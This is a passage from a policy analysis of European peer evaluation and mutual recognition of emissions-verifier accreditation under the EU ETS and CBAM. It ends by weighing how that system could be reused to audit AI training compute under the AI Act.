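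By this measure, evaluators reported about a fifth fewer findings requiring corrective action in 2025 than in 2016. Accreditation bodies may have improved, or evaluators may have become more lenient. But the number of comments more than doubled, and evaluators recorded more findings in total per working day. They may now record as comments some weaknesses they would once have called concerns, and a body can ignore a comment more easily.

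Evaluators still found faults when they worked remotely. According to EA (2022), they worked entirely remotely in 2021, during the pandemic, yet they reported more non-conformities per day than in 2023 or 2025. They may have read more files because they could not travel.

A full evaluation can find many non-conformities. FINAS's *EA Peer Evaluation* describes one that covered all the Finnish accreditation body's work, including verification. The team observed 13 days of assessments in May, planned to observe two more in September, and reported 15 non-conformities.

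EA's totals combine laboratories, inspectors, certifiers and verifiers. They do not show how many findings concerned emissions verification, or how serious the findings were. A missing signature and a failure to witness any verifiers could each count as one non-conformity.

### Suspensions and absences

EA's reports for 2010 to 2016 and 2019 to 2025 record 205 evaluations but only four suspensions: two in 2010, one in 2014 and one in 2021.

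The 2021 case is the best documented. On 24 March, EA suspended Ukraine's accreditation body in the fields of inspection and product certification. ILAC, the worldwide association for laboratory and inspection accreditation, suspended it for inspection the same day, according to ILAC's *Signatory Status of NAAU, Ukraine Suspended*. EA carried out an extraordinary evaluation and lifted its own suspension in October. The case did not involve emissions verification.

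The 2010 suspensions came before EA had recognised any body for emissions verification. The 2014 suspension could have involved emissions verification. EA's report for 2016 does not name the suspended body, but it shows that the field had 25 signatories in 2014, 24 in 2015, and then 25 again. Four other fields also lost one signatory in 2015, so a single body may have dropped out of several fields.

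Extra visits, called extraordinary evaluations, are more common than suspensions. EA (2024) reports extraordinary evaluations of the Cypriot and Hungarian bodies in 2023. Italy's followed in 2025 and Montenegro's in 2026. The Cypriot, Hungarian and Italian bodies stayed in the agreement. EA ended the Belarusian body's membership in May 2023 because the body no longer met the membership requirements (EA, 2024). The decision did not result from the peer evaluation planned for that December, which EA then cancelled.

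If EA suspends an accreditation body, its agreement does not cover accreditations the body grants during the suspension, but firms the body accredited earlier are unaffected. EU law determines whether other countries must accept the certificates. The 2025 rules for imported goods are stricter about failed evaluations.

Some accreditation bodies are outside the agreement for verification even though they have not been suspended. Ireland's, for example, was waiting in mid-2026 for an evaluation that would add validation and verification to its recognised fields. Until the body passes, an Irish verifier can apply to another country's body under the third exception to the home-country rule. The council renewed the Lithuanian and Maltese bodies in 2026 for other fields but not for verification. The most likely reason in small countries is that too few verifiers want accreditation, since operators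 can hire foreign verifiers.

### Why peers may judge well

An evaluator who has accredited verifiers knows where an assessor can cut corners, and is more likely than a government inspector or a management consultant to notice that the assessor always chose the easiest plant or spent half a day on a site that needed two days. Someone without that experience might check only that every file contains a witnessing report. EA's training and the mix of countries on each team also help stop evaluators from treating one country's habits as the rule.

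Accreditation bodies also have a stake in each other's reliability. A verifier accredited in one country can work in the others, so a careless body can cause problems abroad, especially in a country like Ireland that relies on foreign verifiers. If accreditation in one country became a poor guide to a verifier's competence, governments might also start to doubt it elsewhere.

The findings are some evidence that evaluators take the work seriously, because a team that wanted to please its hosts would not usually leave them with 15 non-conformities to correct. In 2016 the council approved bodies unconditionally in four cases, but asked for more information in six and deferred two decisions.

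### Why they may go easy

Accreditation bodies have a reason to be lenient with one another, because each will be evaluated in turn. Direct retaliation is fairly difficult, because EA's secretariat chooses the evaluation teams. EA's standard team for a body active in every field has a leader and four members. If EA chose these five at random from the other 43 signatories, a body that had offended another would have about a one in nine chance of getting an evaluator from that body on its next team, and a higher chance if the team were larger. In the council, however, all signatories can vote on almost every case, so an offended body could retaliate there.

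Evaluators can become lenient without any threat or deal, because every accreditation body has an easier evaluation if borderline failings are generally treated as comments. Personal relationships may encourage this. In EA's *Peer evaluation*, the council's vice-chair, Sergio Guzzi, recalls that after the report is finished, "all things settled and friendships continue". He also calls the work demanding, and friends can criticise each other honestly, but it is harder to recommend suspending a body when its staff are friends.

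At the end of 2025, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) had 182 evaluators, but only about 15 covered verification. That is 0.56 for each of the 27 signatory bodies in verification, the lowest ratio of any field. If each body needs one of these evaluators every four years, an average evaluator takes part about once every two years and will keep meeting the same colleagues. Demand is also growing. EA counted 287 accreditations in validation and verification in 2025, up from 248 in 2024, although its website still gives 248 for the end of 2025. EA scheduled two courses for new evaluators in 2026, which may ease the shortage.

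Evaluators use the same standards and guidance as the people they evaluate, so they may overlook the same weaknesses. This may be a bigger problem than friendship between them. The confusion over yearly witnessing, which EA had to clear up in March 2026, may be an example. The regulation had been in force since 2019, long enough for a full round of peer evaluations. If evaluators had enforced the rule everywhere, EA probably wouldn't have needed to explain it. They may have missed the problem, or misread the rule in the same way as the bodies they were evaluating.

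In 2025, EA's council also chose three subjects for evaluators to give special attention at every accreditation body over the next four years: accreditation across borders, the development of new schemes, and the use of logos and accreditation symbols. None directly concerns how well assessors detect bad work. Under EA's *Risk-based approach for the planning of a peer evaluation* (2022), the plan for each visit also depends on indicators specific to the body, including, according to Guzzi, the number of firms it accredits and its stability and maturity. Tailoring visits this way saves time, but an old and respected body might receive less scrutiny just as its standards were slipping.

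Confidentiality makes all this hard to test. It has a good purpose, because a body will admit problems more readily if they will not be made public. But members have a stake in looking reliable as well as in each other's reliability. A public suspension damages the reputation of the whole system, so every member has a reason to prefer correcting problems privately.

On balance, the evidence suggests that peers are good at finding procedural failings and getting bodies to correct them. There is much less reason to trust them to expose a weakness that most of them share, or to impose a sanction that embarrasses the group. EA could make its work easier to judge by publishing the number and seriousness of findings for each field, without naming the bodies. It would also help to have a second team review some of the same files without seeing the first team's findings.

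### Who checks EA?

The Commission oversees peer evaluation partly through a non-voting observer, who attends the council's meetings and receives the evaluation reports. EA's Advisory Board, which represents interested parties, has a non-voting observer with the same access. National authorities can observe an evaluation if the body being evaluated invites them, and EA encourages this.

The observers are an important safeguard because they can read evaluation reports that the public cannot. If the council renewed a body despite a damning report, the Commission would know and could raise the matter with EA or the Member State responsible for the body. But the observers would have difficulty noticing anything the evaluators had left out of the report.

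The Commission's grants also give it financial influence over EA, and the current four-year funding agreement runs to the end of 2026. The Commission can realistically demand changes from EA. It could also legally replace EA with another organisation, but this would be difficult and very disruptive, because every national accreditation body must belong to the recognised organisation and no other organisation is ready to take over.

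EA also undergoes peer evaluation. Until the end of 2025, two worldwide associations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), shared this task. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over both roles on 1 January 2026. It scheduled a full re-evaluation of EA for the second half of 2026. In April 2026, it extended its recognition of EA to the verification of products' carbon footprints, after nine EA members applied to be included.

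This adds a view from outside Europe, but much of the method is the same. EA based EA-2/02 on the worldwide associations' procedure, so their evaluators are unlikely to question its basic approach. The regional bodies also evaluate one another. EA has agreed to supply a team leader from Portugal's accreditation body for the evaluation of the regional body in the Americas, and other evaluators for the regional bodies in Africa and the Asia-Pacific. The objection about reciprocity therefore also applies at the worldwide level, where there are fewer organisations and they have closer ties.

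## Mutual recognition, and its extension to imported goods

Article 11 of the 2008 regulation requires national authorities to treat accreditation bodies that have passed peer evaluation as equivalent, even if their own governments took no part in the evaluation. They must also accept these bodies' certificates and the opinions of the firms the bodies accredit. Article 67 of the Accreditation and Verification Regulation applies this duty, known as mutual recognition, to emissions trading.

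### What governments must accept

Suppose the Irish cement plant hires a German verifier that DAkkS has accredited for group 6. Under the European Commission's rules, Ireland must accept the certificate and the firm's right to verify the plant's report. The EPA cannot require Irish accreditation or set its own test. It can still inspect the plant and correct the emissions figure, because the duty to accept the certificate covers only the verifier's competence. If Irish inspectors find that the verifier is breaking the rules, the Irish authorities must report the breach to DAkkS.

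Twenty-seven countries would need 351 bilateral agreements (27 × 26 ÷ 2) to recognise each other's accreditation bodies. Evaluating each body once is much simpler, but a verifier with a lenient accreditor at home can then work in the other 26 countries.

Governments must accept a national accreditation body's certificates before EA has finished evaluating the body, provided that EA has started the evaluation and has not identified any non-compliance with the regulation. Article 67 does not define when an evaluation starts. If it starts when EA appoints the team, about seven months before the visit, and ends when EA's council decides, about seven months after the visit, other countries could have to accept the body's certificates for about 14 months without knowing the result.

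The provisional duty could also end abruptly. Read literally, Article 67 would release other governments from it as soon as an evaluator's finding showed a breach of the emissions rules, even if the accreditation body corrected the breach within weeks. Evaluators reported about six findings per evaluation in 2025, across all fields. In practice, governments would probably wait for the council's decision.

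The duty of mutual recognition also covers certificates from the authorities that certify individual verifiers. Each government must check that its own authority is as credible as an evaluated accreditation body.

### Britain without Article 67

The UK left the EU ETS at the end of 2020 and started its own carbon market, but kept the EU's verification rules in an amended form. Its version of the chapter on accreditation bodies, *Requirements concerning accreditation bodies for the accreditation of ETS verifiers*, omits the following:

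- **Article 55(2) to (4):** the option to certify individuals, and the accreditation body's duty to belong to EA.
- **Article 56:** the use of another country's accreditation body.
- **Articles 65 and 66:** peer evaluation and the correction of failings.
- **Article 67:** mutual recognition.
- **Article 68:** the duty to report a foreign verifier's breaches to the body that accredited it.

Britain kept most of the rules on how the accreditation body assesses a verifier, including those on independence, assessment teams and the three-month deadline for complaints. Article 57 still contains an exception for Article 55(2), which no longer exists. Britain's departure therefore shows what happens when countries lose mutual recognition but keep nearly the same standards.

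One result is that a German firm has a British accreditation. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for ETSverification GmbH, a verifier in Münster, covers only aviation in the UK carbon market. The accreditation runs from January 2024 to the end of 2027. The schedule doesn't give the firm's reason for seeking it, but the most likely reason is that a German certificate no longer gives a verifier the right to work in the UK market.

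The firm has to meet ISO/IEC 17029, ISO 14065 and Regulation 2018/2067 as modified by UK law. EU accreditation for the same work would have much the same requirements, so a verifier that wants to serve airlines in both markets has to pay two accreditation bodies to check largely the same things. The EU's lawmakers wanted to avoid this kind of duplication in 2008.

The two sets of rules have also begun to diverge. The British schedule still lists aviation as group 12, which the EU split in 2025. As such changes accumulate, a certificate from one market will become weaker evidence of competence in the other.

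In May 2025, the UK and the EU agreed to work towards linking their carbon markets. A link would let companies in either market surrender allowances from the other, so each side would depend on the other's verifiers. If a British plant left 12,000 tonnes out of its report, it would need 12,000 fewer allowances and could sell them to a plant in Ireland. Total emissions would then exceed the common cap.

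Linking the British and EU carbon markets would make mutual recognition more valuable but would not automatically create it. The agreement would have to require each side to accept the other's verifiers, and would probably need a way for outsiders to evaluate UKAS, since British law no longer requires peer evaluation. EA's agreement already has signatories outside the EU, so the evaluation would be easier to arrange than the legal duty to accept verifiers. Without that duty, ETSverification would still need its British certificate after the markets were linked.

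### A carbon charge on imports

The closest precedent for using the accreditation system in a new field is the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). It puts a carbon price on imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, so that foreign producers gain no advantage over EU producers that must buy allowances. The price depends on the goods' embedded emissions, roughly those released in making them.

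Importers declare these emissions once a year. The first declarations cover 2026 and are due by 30 September 2027, according to EA's *The EU CBAM and the role of accreditation*. An importer can use default values set by the EU or the producer's actual emissions, but an accredited verifier must first check the actual figures.

Suppose a Turkish plant sells 100,000 tonnes of cement clinker to an EU importer. The default value is 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, and the plant actually emits 0.8 tonnes (both figures are invented). Using the actual figure would cut the importer's declaration by 20,000 tonnes, worth about €1.7 million at the average allowance price of 2023. The EU cannot order the plant to admit a verifier, but the plant has good reason to invite one, because otherwise its customer must pay based on the default value. The plant also has a reason to understate its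 emissions, as the Irish cement plant does.

The mechanism is still changing. *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027* (Silva, 2026) reports that it will apply to imports into those two countries from 1 January 2027. *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (Council of the EU, 2026) reports that the Council and Parliament reached a provisional deal on 1 December to strengthen it.

### What the Commission copied and what it changed

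The accreditation rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025), which applied from 1 January 2026, ten days after its publication. In an explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), the text it sent to the Council, the Commission said it wanted the rules to differ as little as possible from those for emissions trading, to save work for verifiers and governments and to help ensure that EU goods were not treated better than imports. It had consulted EA and the TIC Council, the main association of verifiers.

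Much of the regulation is a close copy, from the yearly witnessing of verifiers to the handling of complaints and the grounds for withdrawing an accreditation. The main differences are these:

| | Emissions trading | Imported goods |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that may apply | Those established in a Member State | Those from any country |
| Monitoring plan | The competent authority approves it | The verifier assesses it |
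| Yearly check of the verifier's office | In person | In person or online |
| Exemption for accreditation bodies with an earlier successful evaluation | Up to three years, on request | Up to four years, automatic if the evaluation covered emissions trading |
| After an unsatisfactory peer evaluation | The Member State must correct the problem | The body must also stop work |

The change to the monitoring plan gives the verifier more responsibility. An official in Ireland approves the cement plant's measuring method before the verifier sees any data, but no EU authority approves the Turkish plant's method, so the verifier may be the only one to check it. The European Commission's *Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation for verifiers and national accreditation bodies* (2026) therefore has a chapter on how verifiers should assess monitoring plans, and warns that this may be new even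 to firms with experience of emissions trading.

The regulation also requires verifiers to meet only one of the two main standards, EN ISO/IEC 17029:2019. The Commission's guidance says they must also apply ISO 14065, but the guidance is not binding. Leaving ISO 14065 out of the law avoids the confusion over its editions. However, an accreditation body that refused to accredit a firm only because it did not meet ISO 14065 might find the decision harder to defend on appeal.

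### New activity groups

Annex I of the regulation defines activity groups by product and lists the corresponding groups in emissions trading:

| CBAM group | Covers | Emissions trading groups |
|---|---|---|
| I | Cement, clinker and calcined clay | 1a, 1b, 6, 98 |
| II | Hydrogen and ammonia | 1a, 1b, 8, 98 |
| III | Nitric acid | 1a, 1b, 9, 98 |
| IV | Urea and mixed fertilisers | 1a, 1b, 98 |
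| V | Sintered ore, pig iron, directly reduced iron and crude steel | 1a, 1b, 3, 98 |
| VI | Alloys of iron with manganese, chromium or nickel | 1a, 1b, 4, 98 |
| VII | Unwrought aluminium | 1a, 1b, 4, 5, 98 |
| VIII | Iron, steel and aluminium products | 1a, 1b, 4, 98 |
| L | Capture, use and storage of carbon dioxide | 10, 11 |
| LI | Imported electricity | None |
| LII | Indirect emissions | None |

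Indirect emissions come from generating the electricity that a factory uses. In emissions trading, the power station reports them, so the factory's verifier does not need to check them. Assessors therefore cannot judge a firm in this group by its earlier emissions trading work.

A verifier accredited for emissions trading can apply to extend its accreditation to the corresponding CBAM groups. The accreditation body must take the existing accreditation into account, but must still decide whether the firm meets the new requirements. This partly answers EA's objection that nobody had assessed such firms against those requirements.

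The extension works best if the firm's own accreditation body offers CBAM accreditation. The imaginary Irish firm from the earlier example is accredited for groups 1a, 1b, 6, 8 and 98, which correspond to CBAM groups I, II and IV. But Ireland's body does not offer CBAM accreditation, so the firm would have to apply abroad, where the accreditation body would probably have to assess it more fully than a body already familiar with the firm.

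### Firms from outside the EU

The CBAM regulation lets firms from outside the EU apply to any national accreditation body that accredits CBAM verifiers. The Commission's reasons included a larger supply of verifiers and lower costs. A Turkish verifier can visit a Turkish cement plant more cheaply than a German verifier can, and is more likely to speak the staff's language.

Non-EU firms can therefore choose their accreditor, which the home-country rule normally prevents. They could pick the cheapest or most lenient body. Article 3 does not stop a firm rejected by one body from applying to another. A body that is unable to assess a non-EU firm must explain why, suggest alternatives, and list the firm in its yearly report to the competent authority. But the list leaves out firms that the body assessed and found incompetent, so other bodies might not hear about them.

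Accreditation from a non-EU body does not count as CBAM accreditation. However, a British firm accredited by UKAS under ISO/IEC 17029 may submit that accreditation as evidence of its competence, and the EU body may take it into account. This is much weaker than mutual recognition, because the EU body still makes its own decision. The process would be little faster unless the EU body's assessors were willing to trust UKAS's work.

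### Up to four years without a new evaluation

National accreditation bodies also needed permission to enter the new field. The CBAM regulation automatically exempts a body from a new peer evaluation if it has already passed one for emissions trading. A body that has passed one for another kind of verification can request an exemption, but must show that it meets the new rules. Other Member States must accept certificates from exempt bodies.

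The exemption lasts up to four years from the day EA notifies the body. For a body notified in early 2026, it could run until early 2030, by which time importers would have submitted declarations for 2026, 2027 and 2028. Evaluators may well examine a body's CBAM work sooner, during its next regular evaluation, but the regulation does not require them to.

The 2018 emissions trading rules also let bodies rely on an earlier evaluation, but for no more than three years, and each body had to apply and show that it met the new regulation. That regulation covered the same kind of work as the one it replaced. The later CBAM exemption is longer and easier to obtain, even though CBAM has a different calculation method and many of the plants are outside Europe.

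EA's objection to relying on a verifier's old accreditation also applies to EA's own members. An evaluator who confirmed in 2023 that an accreditation body could judge verifiers of Irish cement plants did not test whether it could judge a verifier who had approved a Turkish plant's monitoring plan. Evaluating more than twenty bodies first would have taken a year or more, so the Commission had little choice but to exempt them if it wanted the system to start in 2026, though it could have made the exemption shorter.

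### The duty to stop

The CBAM regulation is stricter than the emissions trading rules when an accreditation body fails its peer evaluation. Under the regulation, the body must stop all CBAM work until it obtains a satisfactory result. Under the emissions trading rules, it can keep working in its own country while its government corrects the problem, even if other countries no longer have to accept its certificates.

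The Commission introduced the duty to stop so that it would be clearer which certificates other countries had to accept. The duty would prevent new certificates of doubtful value. But suppose a body has accredited eight CBAM verifiers when it fails in February 2030. The regulation does not cancel their certificates, but the body is no longer allowed to carry out the annual checks that keep them valid. Other countries might refuse the verifiers' reports, and importers would then have to find another verifier or use default values.

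These consequences give the government a strong reason to fix its accreditation body quickly. They also give the peer evaluators a reason to avoid an "unsatisfactory" result, a term the regulation does not define. EA has suspended very few bodies even without this rule, and evaluators who know that a negative result would halt a country's CBAM accreditation may prefer to approve the body with conditions. An exempt body could also go several years without an evaluation that would trigger the duty.

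### The first year

EA's task force on CBAM started work in March 2026, two months after the regulation began to apply. On 25 March, EA (2026) published a directory of 21 accreditation bodies that intended to accredit CBAM verifiers. Seven of them planned to accept firms from both their own country and outside the EU.

The European Commission later published its own table of the bodies' progress. GreenSutra's *Which National Accreditation Bodies accept CBAM applications?*, a summary by a consultancy, gives the position on two dates:

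| | 10 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to offer CBAM accreditation | 24 | 24 |
| Ready to accept applications | 11 | 18 |
| Not offering it | 4 | 4 |

The national accreditation bodies of Croatia, Czechia, Hungary, Norway, Romania and Slovenia had agreed to offer the service but were not ready in October. Hungary's had been due to open in August. Cyprus, Estonia, Ireland and Malta did not offer the service. Seven bodies accepted non-EU firms: those of France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Sweden. The Dutch body also had an agreement with its Turkish counterpart, and the Swedish body had one with Ukraine's.

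Luxembourg's body was among the first eleven to open, but *Verification of emission*, on the Luxembourg government's environment portal, says the body does not accredit verifiers for emissions trading. It therefore seems unlikely to have qualified for the automatic exemption. Unless it obtained one on request, other countries would not have to accept its certificates until EA had at least started to evaluate it.

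The Commission published its detailed guidance on 24 August, almost eight months after the rules took effect. EA then announced in *Publication of new EU Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation* that it would soon publish more details on the accreditation process. Firms that applied early had to prepare without the guidance or these details.

The Commission had expected the first accreditations around September, and at least two firms had one by the end of November. DAkkS accredited TÜV SÜD Industrie Service on 18 November (Pollution Online, *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation*, 2026). A week later, the UK certification firm CARES announced that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it. CARES's accreditation is valid until 1 December 2027 (Haas, *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*, 2026), which is only about a year, although the regulation allows five.

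CARES is a British firm with an EU accreditation, the reverse of the Münster case. It hopes to serve steelmakers in the Gulf and already has a subsidiary in Dubai. Linking the UK and EU carbon markets could reduce its work at home, but Gulf steelmakers would still need verification. CBAM exempts goods from countries whose carbon markets are fully linked to the EU's, as long as their producers actually pay the carbon price.

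Luxembourg's government had expected a shortage of verifiers and advised companies to plan their 2026 costs using default values. It said the EU had reduced the mark-up on those values for 2026 and 2027 because verifiers might be scarce. The Commission also surveyed potential applicants worldwide to estimate how much work they could take on, according to EA's *Publication of a survey targeting verifiers*.

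It is too early to judge the verifiers by complaints. The first declarations cover the whole of 2026, so few if any firms could have finished verifying a report for that year by early December. Verifiers will be busiest in the months before September 2027, when they must also visit in person every plant that needs verification for the first time.

### What had to exist first

The Commission could copy the accreditation rules so closely because it already had most of what verifiers needed, most importantly a method for calculating emissions. The rules for measuring a plant's emissions build on those of the EU ETS, which companies and verifiers had used for years. The Commission then added the emissions from precursors, the materials that go into a product. If the Turkish plant sells cement made with clinker from another plant, it must count the emissions from making that clinker, and its verifier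 may have to rely on another verifier's report for the figure.

Importers also had a practice period from October 2023 until the end of 2025, when they reported embedded emissions without paying for them. This gave the Commission time to revise the method before payments depended on it.

The second requirement was a supply of trained people. Many auditors at emissions trading verifiers already knew how to check a kiln or a steelworks. The Commission's guidance advises experienced firms to learn the new calculation method and adapt their procedures, while newcomers are advised to study the whole verification process and the ISO standards as well. Accreditation bodies also had relevant experience, since most had already passed a peer evaluation for emissions trading. EA had needed its two-year programme from 2013 to reach that point.

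Default values let the charge apply before there were enough verifiers. If every importer had needed a verified figure from the start, the delays of 2026 could have stopped trade or forced the EU to postpone the charge. Instead, an importer without a verifier uses the default values and pays more. A scheme for training compute would need a similar fallback if it began before enough auditors were ready.

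Accreditation was slow even with these advantages. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 November 2025, and TÜV SÜD, one of Europe's largest testing groups, received its accreditation 363 days later.

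## The argument for reuse, and what a compute auditor would check

Extending accreditation to training compute would be a bigger step than extending it to imported goods. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. There is a settled method for calculating and documenting training compute.
2. An accreditation body can observe enough real audits, with the help of independent experts, to judge whether an auditor is competent.
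3. Several countries have such bodies and will let each other examine their work.
4. Competent auditors would catch the false reports that matter.

If all four are true, governments could accept accredited compute audits from abroad, as Ireland accepts the opinion of a German emissions verifier.

Parts of this argument are already in print. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, notes that checking a developer's figures directly would require the authority or "a trusted third party" to have access to the hardware. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers produce itemised compute accounts that someone could audit, much like financial accounts. Neither discusses who would accredit the auditors or whether other countries should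 accept their opinions. The full argument covers both questions by borrowing the upper levels of the emissions system.

The premises about accreditation bodies depend on how many audits there are and how far governments trust each other. The other two depend on what an auditor can find out about a training run.

### What the EU asks developers to report

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers of general-purpose models below the threshold must still record training compute, training time and energy use in technical documentation that the authorities can ask to see. The 2026 amendments to the Act seem to have left the threshold unchanged, since Mayer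 Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) does not include it in its list of changes.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it would have good reason to welcome outside auditors.

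The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. An annex allows developers to use any method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, but the Commission expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The cement plant has much less freedom because it must follow its approved monitoring plan.

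The 30% margin matters most just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The true figure could also be above the threshold for any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

An emissions verifier must treat an error of more than 2% as material in the report of a plant as large as the Irish one. The 30% is a tolerance for the developer's own estimate, whereas the 2% determines which errors the verifier acts on. The guidelines have no equivalent of the 2%, so a scheme for compute audits would need to set one. A flat percentage would not work well, because a developer's duties change only at the threshold, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide costs the cement plant money. A 20% error at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not affect the developer's duties, but a 2% error at 9.9 × 10^24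 could.

The timing also differs, because the cement plant reports on a year that has ended, whereas a developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins. Erben and colleagues think that developers usually have a reliable estimate of training compute by the time they commit chips to the main run, at most about two weeks before it starts. At that stage, an auditor could check only the assumptions behind the forecast, which ISO/IEC 17029 treats as validation. The auditor could verify the compute used only after the run ended.

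Developers cannot yet use a harmonised standard either. The Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). The Commission refers developers to a code of practice instead, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### One model, two estimates

The guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model and its training data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly:

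6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation, which allows for the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, according to Erben and colleagues.

The other method starts from the hardware:

number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

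Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run actually achieves. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. Suppose that the run lasted 75 days, or 6.48 million seconds, at 40% utilisation (both figures are assumptions). That is about 29.5 million chip-hours, and the estimate is:

16,384 × (6.48 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP

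This is about 11% more than the first estimate, but the result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 35% it would be 3.7 × 10^25, and at 45% it would be 4.7 × 10^25. For Llama the choice does not matter, because all these figures are well over the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models for which developers had published enough information, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. With a gap that large, a smaller model could be over the threshold by one method and under it by the other.

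A compute auditor would trace each number to its source, as the emissions verifier traces the coal figure to an invoice. The saved model contains the parameter count, and the logs of the system that feeds data to the model should contain the token count. The auditor could check the number of chips against purchase or rental invoices, and the length of the training run against the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips.

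Utilisation is harder to check. Developers commonly calculate it from the number of tokens the model processes per second. If the auditor uses the developer's figure, the hardware estimate is no longer independent of the first one. A developer that reported half its true token count would also halve its calculated utilisation, and both methods would give the same wrong answer. The auditor would need separate evidence of how heavily the chips were used, such as on-chip activity counters or electricity records.

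An auditor also has to recognise when the simple formula does not apply. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, an auditor who entered the full trillion would overstate its compute by a factor of about 31.

In some kinds of training, the formula misses most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move but only about 10^11 to learn from it. An auditor who counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. This matters more in practice now that developers train language models by having them generate many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones.

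### What should count as training?

Even if auditors agree on the arithmetic, they can disagree about which activities to count. The European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with exceptions that include safety tests and research that helps only by teaching the staff something.

Erben and colleagues would count the compute that directly updates the model, plus any work that depends on the model's current state. They would leave out the compute used to generate training data that other models could also use. They compare such data to text written by people, and point out that an auditor may be unable to tell which model produced it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted.

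Casper and colleagues would count almost everything a developer spends on a project, because a developer could shift work into any category that the rules exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that served as its teacher. Casper and colleagues would still exempt work done solely to reduce risks to society, so that the rules do not discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose this exemption because safety training can also make a model more capable.

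The table applies the three approaches to an imaginary model. All amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Activity | Amount | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Generating private training data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Training by trial and reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
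| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Abandoned versions of the model | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Training a larger model as its teacher | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | | **10.1** | **9.1** | **13.8** |

The model exceeds the threshold under two of the three approaches and falls below it under the third, although nobody disputes how much compute each activity used.

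An auditor working under EU law would follow the Commission's guidelines, but those leave room for disagreement too. Suppose half of the private training data came from a batch that the developer rejected in full. The guidelines count discarded data if the developer generated it to select the best examples, but exclude failed experiments in generating data. One auditor might treat the rejected batch as part of the selection process and arrive at 10.1, while another might treat it as a failed experiment and arrive at 9.6. Both could defend their decision, and the developer would presumably prefer to hire the second.

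The guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. Read literally, this would let the developer lower its total to 9.1 by publishing its private data. Casper and colleagues anticipate a similar loophole and suggest that developers still count resources they released in the six months or so before starting a project.

The first premise is therefore only partly true. The formulas are well established, and the EU has a reasonably detailed set of counting rules, though developers choose their own methods. This may be enough for audits within the EU, especially for models far above the threshold. But mutual recognition also requires countries to agree on what to count. A country outside the EU might adopt the broader approach and set a threshold of, say, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A competent EU auditor could correctly conclude that the imaginary model used 10.1 × 10^24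 FLOP, and that country's government still would not know whether the model exceeded its threshold.

### Checking a run that the developer has declared

A developer can avoid the extra duties by declaring a training run but understating its compute, or by keeping the whole run secret. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems because they call for different evidence.

For a declared run, they suggest that the regulator compare the two estimates with each other and with other information, such as energy use. They would treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. This threshold is lenient, but estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so smaller gaps are hard to interpret. They acknowledge that the comparison would not detect fraud, since the developer supplies the information for both estimates.

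An auditor with access to the developer's systems could do better. To make its records consistent, a developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP but reported 9 × 10^24 would have to hide more than half of the tokens and find another explanation for more than half of the chip-hours. It might claim that the chips were answering customers' questions. The auditor could check that claim against the number of questions customers sent, or rerun a short section of the training to see how long it takes. The developer could forge these records too, but it would have to keep many forgeries consistent, and more of its staff would have to know.

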